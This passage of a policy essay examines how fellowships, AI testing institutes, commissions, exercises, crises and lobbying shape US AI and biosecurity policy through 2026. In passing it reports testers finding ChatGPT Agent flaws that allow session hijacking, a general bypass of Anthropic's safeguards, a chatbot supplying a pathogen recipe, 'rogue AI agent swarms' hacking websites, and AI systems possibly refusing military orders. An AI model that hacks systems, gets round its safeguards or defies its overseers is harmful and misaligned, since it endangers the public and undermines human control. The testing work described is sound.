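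In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading work on AI legislation with three other senators, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. A fellow in another senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows' network would shift attention from rules on present harms, which would restrict technology companies sooner, to long-term dangers.

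Zwetsloot replied that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that some people who have worked for AI companies become their critics.

The critics made two separate accusations against the donors. The first was that they had money at stake. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The second was that they believe AI could cause a catastrophe and have paid to spread that belief, which could be true even if they never profited from it. Horizon's rules against donor interference do not fully answer the second accusation, because fellows who already share the donors' concerns would not need instructions.

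Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, and its placements are at least mixed by party. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

The same article describes a possible case of influence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a Horizon fellow in his office when he introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, and many effective altruists favour controls on chip exports to China. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing passes a hoop test but is weak evidence of influence, since national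 security conservatives often want such controls too.

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, asked four federal agencies whether outside organisations were paying staff who worked on President Biden's AI order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) records that he later questioned RAND about its part in drafting the order. Cruz had a political motive, but he had identified a real gap, because agencies did not have to report secondments to the government's central personnel office. Congress's auditor had warned in 2022 that the office did not know how often agencies used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

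Documents released since then give the clearest example of a seconded expert shaping a major decision. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House adviser who had founded CSET, brought in Ben Buchanan from the centre. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, but the federal government reimbursed Georgetown University for Buchanan's salary each month. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

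This case shows that an expert on loan can have a large influence, but it doesn't show that a donor directed that influence. Donors often support people who already agree with them, but they can still change policy by affecting which of many qualified people are available when a government is hiring.

The donors have since reduced one of the conflicts. In 2025 Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November. The fellowships have continued. A notice from Rutgers University's careers service lists Horizon salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, while House staff in Kao and Ji's data earned just under $45,000 on average, so a donor can provide an office with someone the office could not easily afford to hire.

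### Government AI institutes

Governments can also employ experts directly. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. The United States soon followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both test frontier models, largely through voluntary agreements with the developers.

Their clearest effect has been on technical decisions inside companies. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote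 the same month that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards' structure instead of patching the single flaw.

Cause and effect are much easier to trace here than in a campaign for a law, because the testers reported a specific fault and the company then fixed it. Companies benefit from looking cooperative but gain little by inventing faults in their own products. Other testers might have found the same faults later, in which case the institutes' work only led to earlier fixes.

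Their effect on legislation is less direct. The British institute provided the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, which Californian officials drew on to explain SB 53.

Voluntary testing also leaves the institutes dependent on the companies they examine. A developer that dislikes the findings can offer less access next time, and testers who know this may soften their criticism. The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described show that cooperation can produce useful results, but both companies chose to cooperate and chose what to publish.

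### Commissions and their success rates

A commission gathers former officials, specialists and sometimes serving legislators to recommend what a government should do. Members with good political connections can then promote the recommendations, which people who write university reports often cannot do.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private body, made 33 recommendations in 2015, including a single national strategy for biodefence. Congress ordered such a strategy the next year, and the White House published it in 2018. In 2021 the commission reviewed the detailed actions it had proposed and judged that the government had completed very few and partly carried out most. This record can be called a success only if partly completed actions count.

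Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commission issued proposals and draft legal text as it worked, so legislators could put some of them into the annual defence bill before the final report came out in 2021. That bill is a valuable route into law because Congress passes one every year, even when most other bills fail.

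The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology included serving members of Congress, and Senator Todd Young chaired it. In its 2025 report, the commission made 49 recommendations and asked for at least $15 billion over five years. If Congress provided a tenth of that, one evaluator might record the funding recommendation as adopted and another as ignored. Any adoption rate for these commissions therefore depends on who is counting and how they treat partial adoption. A commission's staff and members know its proposals best, but they also have the strongest reason to count generously.

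The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported in recent years that agencies carried out roughly 70 to 77 per cent of its recommendations within four years. This rate is not directly comparable with the biodefence commission's much weaker record, because the two bodies ask for different things. The auditors usually ask one agency to fix a particular problem, and they show the agency a draft first. They then check progress for years and report it to the legislators who set the agency's budget. A commission may ask Congress to create an office, pass a law and spend billions, and may close before anyone acts.

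A high rate can even reflect low ambition, since a commission could beat the auditors' record by recommending only new working groups and reports. Neither kind of rate measures counterfactual effect.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee. It can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on companies for information, come to share their assumptions, or hope to work for them later. Kao and Ji found that House staffers stay just over two years on average and often leave for lobbying jobs, which gives some of them a reason not to offend future employers.

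People with industry ties hold important posts in AI policy. The venture capitalist David Sacks was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence. He held the post as a special government employee, a temporary status. *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force* (Bracken, 2026) reported in August that Democratic lawmakers had objected to a Federal Reserve panel that included three people with "direct financial ties to the AI industry". The lawmakers wanted the panel to include the views of American workers.

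Such ties make capture more likely but do not prove it. Proof would require showing that officials' decisions served the industry at the public's expense, and that they would have decided differently without the ties. This is hard to show for the chip export controls. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them, so a critic can point to a company that wanted the policy, but the controls also reduced American chipmakers' sales. A rule can please one part of the AI industry and harm another, whether or not it is right for national security.

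Keeping out everyone with industry experience could also make capture worse. Officials who don't understand a technology have to rely on the people selling it, and the TechCongress fellows were useful in meetings with lobbyists because they understood the technology. A former engineer at an AI company may be best able to tell a committee that three days is enough time to report an incident.

How an expert is paid may also matter. A speaker at an event recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) argued that the form of funding affects a think tank's independence more than its source does. On this view, short project grants restrict researchers, while general funding lets them choose their own questions. The argument also applies to fellows, who may have to please a host or a donor's network to get their next job. Limits on each donor's share of funding, like those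 at TechCongress, reduce dependence on any one donor. A public register of secondments would at least let outsiders see who was paying whom.

Zwetsloot himself argues that fellowships are no long-term solution and that government needs permanent expertise of its own. Congress had such expertise in its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members from the mid-1970s until Congress stopped funding it in the mid-1990s. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in late October to bring the office back under a new name. It would have to answer questions within two weeks, which is fast enough for some committee votes but too slow for a claim made two days before a vote.

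The new office might also have the problem of outside ties, because its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or companies for up to a year. It may never open, since similar bills have failed. The current bill specifies no funding, and the most recent request was for $6 million, compared with the roughly $10 million a year that donors gave Horizon between 2022 and 2024.

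## Exercises, demonstrations and crises

A minister can hear a danger explained clearly and still do nothing, because other problems feel more real. No serving politician has experienced an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could shut down. Officials can come to believe in such a risk by taking part in a simulated crisis, watching a demonstration, or living through a similar real event.

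### Kingdon's account

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that for a long-neglected idea to suddenly get serious attention, three things that develop mostly independently have to come together. Officials must recognise a problem, which they may learn about from statistics, complaints about an existing programme or a focusing event. Specialists must have a proposal ready that looks workable and affordable. Political conditions must also be favourable, which depends on elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests.

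Kingdon calls such a moment a "policy window", which can close quickly. Officials lose interest when the event fades, when a failed attempt discourages them, or when they feel they have done something about the problem, however small. The people Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs therefore prepare a solution in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

Suppose newspapers reveal that a developer hid a serious AI incident for six weeks. A research group that had already drafted a rule requiring developers to report such incidents within three days could send it to the minister the next morning. A group that started drafting that day would still have to define a "serious" incident, consult lawyers and find a sponsor, and it might finish after the minister had turned to other issues.

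Kingdon also found that focusing events rarely push a subject to the top of the agenda by themselves. More often they reinforce a worry that officials already had. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) supports this by comparing American disasters. Congress paid more attention to preventing future damage after earthquakes than after hurricanes, which Birkland attributes to an organised community of scientists and engineers who pressed for specific measures on earthquakes.

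Kingdon's account fits almost any history, which is its weakness. After a law passes, a historian can usually find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and if it fails, the historian can usually find that one of the three was missing. The account is more useful for checking beforehand whether all three are present than for explaining the outcome afterwards.

### How an exercise works

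In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a fictional crisis. The organisers write a scenario and assign roles, such as president, health minister or head of an AI company. A facilitator releases news in stages, perhaps through mock newscasts like NTI's, and gives participants limited time to agree on a response. In some exercises a control team works out the consequences of each decision, while in others the organisers fix the next stage in advance. Participants then discuss what went wrong, and the organisers often publish recommendations.

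During an exercise, a minister who agreed in a briefing that agencies should "coordinate" may have to ask a developer for its records and discover that no law requires it to hand them over. Players who find such a gap themselves may take it more seriously than if a campaigner had told them about it.

However, the organisers choose the scenario, so they can build in the lesson they want players to learn. A vivid story can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations within a year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it is one of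 the ways in which the first can happen:

**P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)**

Yet the second group's typical estimate was 0.47 per cent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 per cent. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension and made it easier to imagine. A crisis exercise supplies many such details.

That experiment tested written forecasts, not an exercise. No well-known study has randomly assigned senior officials to an exercise and then compared their decisions with those of officials who did not take part. Most evaluations ask participants whether they found the exercise useful, or test whether they know their emergency plans better. A fairer test would randomly choose which legislators to invite, as the Brazilian study did with mayors.

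### Dark Winter and Clade X

The Dark Winter exercise took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. A Johns Hopkins biodefence centre and three partner organisations asked a group of mostly former senior officials to act as the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Governor Frank Keating of Oklahoma played himself. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. After two weeks of the scenario, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths.

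Nunn and Keating described the exercise to a House subcommittee the following month. On 20 September, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington, people involved in Dark Winter briefed Vice President Dick Cheney. One of them, Randall Larsen, has said he showed Cheney a test tube of a harmless relative of anthrax to demonstrate how easily someone could carry a weapon into the building. In November the government ordered 155 million more doses of smallpox vaccine, which, with existing supplies, would be enough for every American.

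The testimony is on the public record, but the claim that Dark Winter led to the order is much harder to support. The government had already contracted for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, and the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, both came between the exercise and the larger order. The exercise may have helped direct the response towards smallpox, since the anthrax letters were not an obvious reason to buy smallpox vaccine. But officials had other reasons to fear smallpox, including what defectors had revealed about the Soviet weapons programme.

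The scenario was also pessimistic in assuming that each patient would infect ten others. An analysis of historical outbreaks by Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, published later in 2001, suggested between 3.5 and 6. Starting from one case, the third round of spread produces 1,000 new cases if each person infects ten others, but 125 if each infects five. The wider public was less convinced than the White House. In late 2002 the government planned to vaccinate up to 500,000 health workers against smallpox, but only about 40,000 accepted.

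Clade X, a one-day exercise that the Center for Health Security ran in May 2018, had a closer connection to Congress. Its players included Susan Brooks, a serving Republican congresswoman, and Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader. In the scenario, a fictional group released an engineered virus that killed about 150 million people. In July 2018 Brooks introduced a bill to renew the main US law on preparing for health emergencies, and a version of it passed in 2019. The timing is consistent with the exercise having influenced the bill, but the old law was about to lapse anyway, and Brooks had sponsored biodefence legislation as early as 2015. The exercise may have strengthened her existing commitment.

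Exercises that governments run on themselves often leave a clearer record. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. According to evidence at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations by June 2020. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a new influenza virus spreading from China. Its draft report described supply shortages and confusion about which agency was in charge, and both problems recurred when Covid-19 arrived a few months later. Officials learned about problems from both exercises, but nobody with enough power made them fix those problems in time.

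### AI exercises and demonstrations

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. The paper draws lessons from what players did during the games, such as how hard they found it to cooperate once a race had begun. It does not show whether they behaved differently when they returned to their jobs.

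The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a better-documented result. In June 2024 it brought together more than 50 AI specialists from government and industry to rehearse responding to a cyberattack involving an AI system, and it held a second exercise that September. In January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents and credited the two exercises with helping to shape it. The agency was already writing the playbook and had the power to publish it, so it could use the lessons from the exercises. But companies' use of the playbook is voluntary.

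In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity consultant, took a box of test tubes to a White House office building, Bloomberg reported the following year. He told officials that the tubes held the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. President Biden's order on AI followed in October 2023 and included the first version of the DNA screening rules for federally funded research. Specialists had wanted stronger screening for more than a decade, so the demonstration may have made an old proposal seem urgent. It could not show how much the chatbot had helped someone with Casagrande's expertise.

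### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The most disputed experiments make a virus more harmful or better at spreading between mammals. In 2011 Dutch and American teams reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

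In June 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington, and the CDC disclosed that it had accidentally sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That month a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits. Hundreds of others later signed its statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such work could be done safely and was important for understanding disease.

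On 17 October the White House cited the recent accidents and stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or easier for them to catch through the air. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) exempted ten of them.

None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments. On their own, they were an argument for better handling of dangerous samples, and the CDC responded by closing two laboratories and halting shipments. Campaigners linked the accidents to a different danger by arguing that if the country's leading laboratories could lose track of anthrax and smallpox, nobody should trust them with a new pandemic virus. Their request was simple and had been debated for several years, and the president could stop federal funding without Congress.

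The pause probably came in 2014 because of the accidents, and the campaign is probably why it covered these experiments. The evidence for the campaign's influence is circumstantial, but anthrax and smallpox accidents seem unlikely to have led to a pause on flu research if nobody had been arguing for one.

The pause ended much more quietly. A consultancy produced an analysis of about a thousand pages, an advisory board made recommendations in 2016, and the White House issued guidance in January 2017. In December 2017 the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The campaigners had won the risk assessment they asked for, but a case-by-case review run by the department that funded the research had replaced the pause. By then the accidents were three years old, and researchers whose work had stopped had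 a much stronger reason to follow the process than the public did. The government introduced new oversight rules from 2024 onwards.

### Official reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Politicians could not easily check this skill and mostly had to rely on Anthropic, which benefits when people think its models are powerful. In an outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI later found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model had become at finding them.

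SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes a House subcommittee's discussion with company executives and academics soon after the announcement. Many members said they were worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Other members brought up fake pornography, chatbots handling government data, energy use, and AI systems that might refuse military orders on moral grounds. One asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

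In Kingdon's terms, these lawmakers had each recognised a different problem, and they had no shared proposal. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not have faith in Congress to put "common sense guardrails in place". The lawmakers who attended were probably also more interested in AI than most of Congress.

### The Senate's frontier AI bill

A second wave of alarm came closer to producing legislation. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned in early September. He said he left partly because people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI issued warnings at about the same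 time. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders about real incidents in which "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites, and asked for a vote on a bill they had already introduced.

News reports connected Coxon's resignation with a Senate bill under negotiation between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Rozen, the draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing how the government might block the release of an unsafe model, and a right for companies to challenge that decision in court. In return, states would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws.

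The resignation did not create this bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) says that it builds on one that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress. The alarm seems to have given the talks more publicity and perhaps more speed, but only briefly:

| Date in 2026 | State of the bill |
|---|---|
| 10 September | Senators may introduce it "as early as next week" |
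| 11 September | Negotiators disagree about how far it should go |
| 16 September | The chance to act before the November elections is "essentially shut" |
| 29 September | Talks are at a standstill |
| 18 November | Still a draft |

The first two entries come from Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). The next two come from Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The last comes from ethanelasky's *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026), an essay for people who work on AI safety.

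Cruz said in late September that the committee could now consider the bill only in the session after the election. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported that the bill had been introduced. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets, so even a version introduced this month would have only a few weeks to pass.

In September, Congress was considering the Senate draft, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a House bill requiring developers to publish safety plans, and another requiring a "kill switch". But Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support. Whether to override state laws divided people who otherwise wanted regulation. A coalition of advocacy groups used the summer's incidents to press for binding standards and compulsory independent testing in a letter to the Senate on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter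 also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Political conditions were unfavorable to new AI rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and the House was about to begin a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and suggested that he would not sign new rules. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes Thune as saying that "guardrails there make sense to me", but he could not secure the support of the House or the president. Baumgartner and colleagues found that reformers rarely succeed against a resistant administration, which would have predicted the result better than the amount of alarm.

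November's elections may have created another opportunity for policy change. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). In a letter about the party's leadership contest, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) calls for a "day-one plan" and a special Senate committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen, who wants to replace Chuck Schumer as the party's Senate leader, has promised to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

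Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, by Hickenlooper's count, but most bills need 60 votes, so they will still need Republicans such as Thune, who will no longer control the Senate's timetable. Trump could also veto a bill. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026), but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

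### Can advocates wait for a crisis?

If events cause most policy changes, advocates might save their money until one happens. Solender notes that Democrats and Republicans now pass laws together most often after crises, and cites the large bills on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. A few days of warnings from AI company employees also seem to have got more attention from congressional leaders than many months of briefings.

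Comparing several crises shows why attention is not enough.

| Event | Proposal | Politics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toxic medicine kills over 100 Americans, 1937 | Drug safety bill, before Congress since 1933 | Administration in favour | 1938 law requires evidence of safety before sale |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Oil-spill bills, stalled for more than a decade | Opposition weakens after the spill | 1990 law, which leaves states free to be stricter |
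| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | Wider background checks on gun buyers | President in favour, but only 54 of the 60 Senate votes needed | No law |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | $65 billion White House plan for future pandemics, 2021 | Congress reluctant to spend more | Little of the money |
| AI incidents and warnings, 2026 | Several competing bills | President and Speaker opposed, elections near | No federal law by early December |

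In both successes, Congress had been considering a proposal for years before the event. The oil-spill bills had stalled over whether federal law should override stricter state laws, the same issue as with the Senate's AI draft. After Sandy Hook, a proposal was ready but failed for lack of votes, and the same happened with Covid-19 even after a million American deaths. Five famous cases can't show how often crises lead to laws, but they do show that even a very large disaster doesn't guarantee one.

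Events and advocacy can both deserve credit for the same decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure has a 2 per cent chance of passing in a year with a crisis but no prepared proposal, 3 per cent with a proposal but no crisis, and 20 per cent with both. Most of the 20 per cent comes from the combination, so if the measure passes in a year with both, it would almost certainly have failed without either one.

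Waiting for a disaster to prompt reform is also more dangerous with the risks discussed here. Oil spills and toxic medicines harm a limited number of people, and the survivors can change the law. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before Congress can respond, and a loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Smaller events are safer to learn from but easier to dismiss, and officials tend to respond to the danger they have just seen. If an AI system breaks into websites, officials are likely to see the need for better cybersecurity, but someone has to explain why the incident might also matter for biological weapons or loss of control.

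ethanelasky argues that advocates should have an ambitious bill ready for a large enough warning, and compares it to the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. The comparison also contains a warning. Officials had wanted many of that law's surveillance powers for years, and legislators had little time to read the text before voting. AI companies and security agencies can keep bills ready too, including ones that override state safety laws or give the government excessive powers. Advocates who publish their drafts before a crisis give critics time to find the mistakes, and give legislators something to compare with whatever else arrives that week.

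## Elections, lobbying money and public pressure

Even a well-prepared bill needs legislators who will vote for it, so campaigners also try to change what legislators gain or lose by their decisions. Money can buy access to people already in office. Donors also spend it on elections, where it may change who wins or frighten candidates away from a position. Public pressure works through voters, by convincing politicians that a position is safe or will lose them votes.

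### What donors get from a congressional office

In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the US House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. Kalla and Broockman (2016) turned its campaign into a field experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. CREDO emailed the offices of 191 members from one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local supporters. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. A random third of the emails called them "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents".

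| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone from the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Offices were only slightly more likely to offer donors a meeting, but much more likely to send someone senior. The second row is based on small numbers (8 of 64 offices against 3 of 127), though chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The evidence on members of Congress themselves is weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one found 7 per cent of the time.

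The email did not say that the donors had given to the member they wanted to meet. Someone who regularly gives that member large sums probably gets more attention than these donors did. But some offices may have responded because they took the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

The experiment provides little evidence about votes. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and several had never answered CREDO's request. A rough calculation suggests why the effect on policy could be small. In Zelizer's experiment with a legislative staffer, briefings raised support for bills by about five percentage points. If a meeting with a member or chief of staff had the same effect, ten extra meetings per hundred offices would raise average support by half a percentage point. But wealthy donors can ask for many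 meetings, and can ask while a bill is still being drafted.

American charities cannot give money to candidates, so a safety group with charitable status can't do this itself, although its supporters can donate as individuals.

### Lobbying totals and meeting counts

AI companies also pay lobbyists to seek access for them. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm.

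These sums are small for such companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion. They could therefore spend many times more on lobbying if a bill seriously threatened them.

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, but lobbying totals add Anthropic's spending to that of companies with opposing aims. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Even a total for one side would poorly predict the result, because Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explain little about which side wins.

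Meeting records show a larger imbalance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society 12 and academics one. At Britain's technology ministry, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1 between late 2024 and the end of 2025. By lgonza's count, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings about AI there, while all non-industry voices together had 28.

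Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, which know things about their products that officials need to learn. A count of meetings also treats one about where to build an office the same as one about weakening a safety rule. Ministers may meet people because they already agree with them. A company that fears a new law will ask for more meetings, so a high count can be a sign that it is losing. In the same year as the 84 industry meetings, European negotiators agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, despite objections from many companies. Lobbying may have weakened the law, but finding out would require comparing its drafts with what the companies asked for.

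The counts are still useful, because an official who hears nine accounts from industry for every one from elsewhere may never learn what industry leaves out. They also miss a lot, since British records, for example, exclude MPs' meetings, special advisers' meetings and informal contact.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in this year's elections for Congress. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the main donors. Its rival, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and has significant backing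 from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its millions could not be spent on elections, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. The figures probably overlap, so subtracting one from the other would not give the industry's share. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in donations to industry-linked super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. That total includes money from Anthropic, so it does not measure opposition to regulation.

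The table lists some of the races in which AI money was spent for or against a candidate. The first two rows use Stan's figures, and the rest come from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
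| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First's network: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
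| Alabama 2nd District | Public First's network: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Democrats did well across the country, and most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Given that national trend, a Democrat who won with a safety group's help might have won without it, and Graham might have lost regardless of what Leading the Future spent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The November results are consistent with that, but they can't show how the same candidates would have done with less money.

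### Alex Bores and Carrick Flynn

The New York primary was the two networks' most expensive race. Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him, and Public First spent almost twice as much to support him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. In June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

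If Leading the Future aimed to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, it gained little, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. It may have wanted to frighten other candidates. The threat of attack can work without any spending, since a candidate who stays silent about AI never becomes a target. Kalla and Broockman compare studying only the money that groups spend to counting guns as a factor in robbery only when someone fires one.

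The attack on Bores also encouraged people to give to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving money after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and campaigning, because he did not want politicians to feel that they "can't say anything". Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost, so he has a reason to look for something good in the result, but other events fit his account. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, and Leading the Future spent less in the autumn than its opponents had expected. Nobody seems to have measured whether candidates elsewhere said less about AI as a result of the spending.

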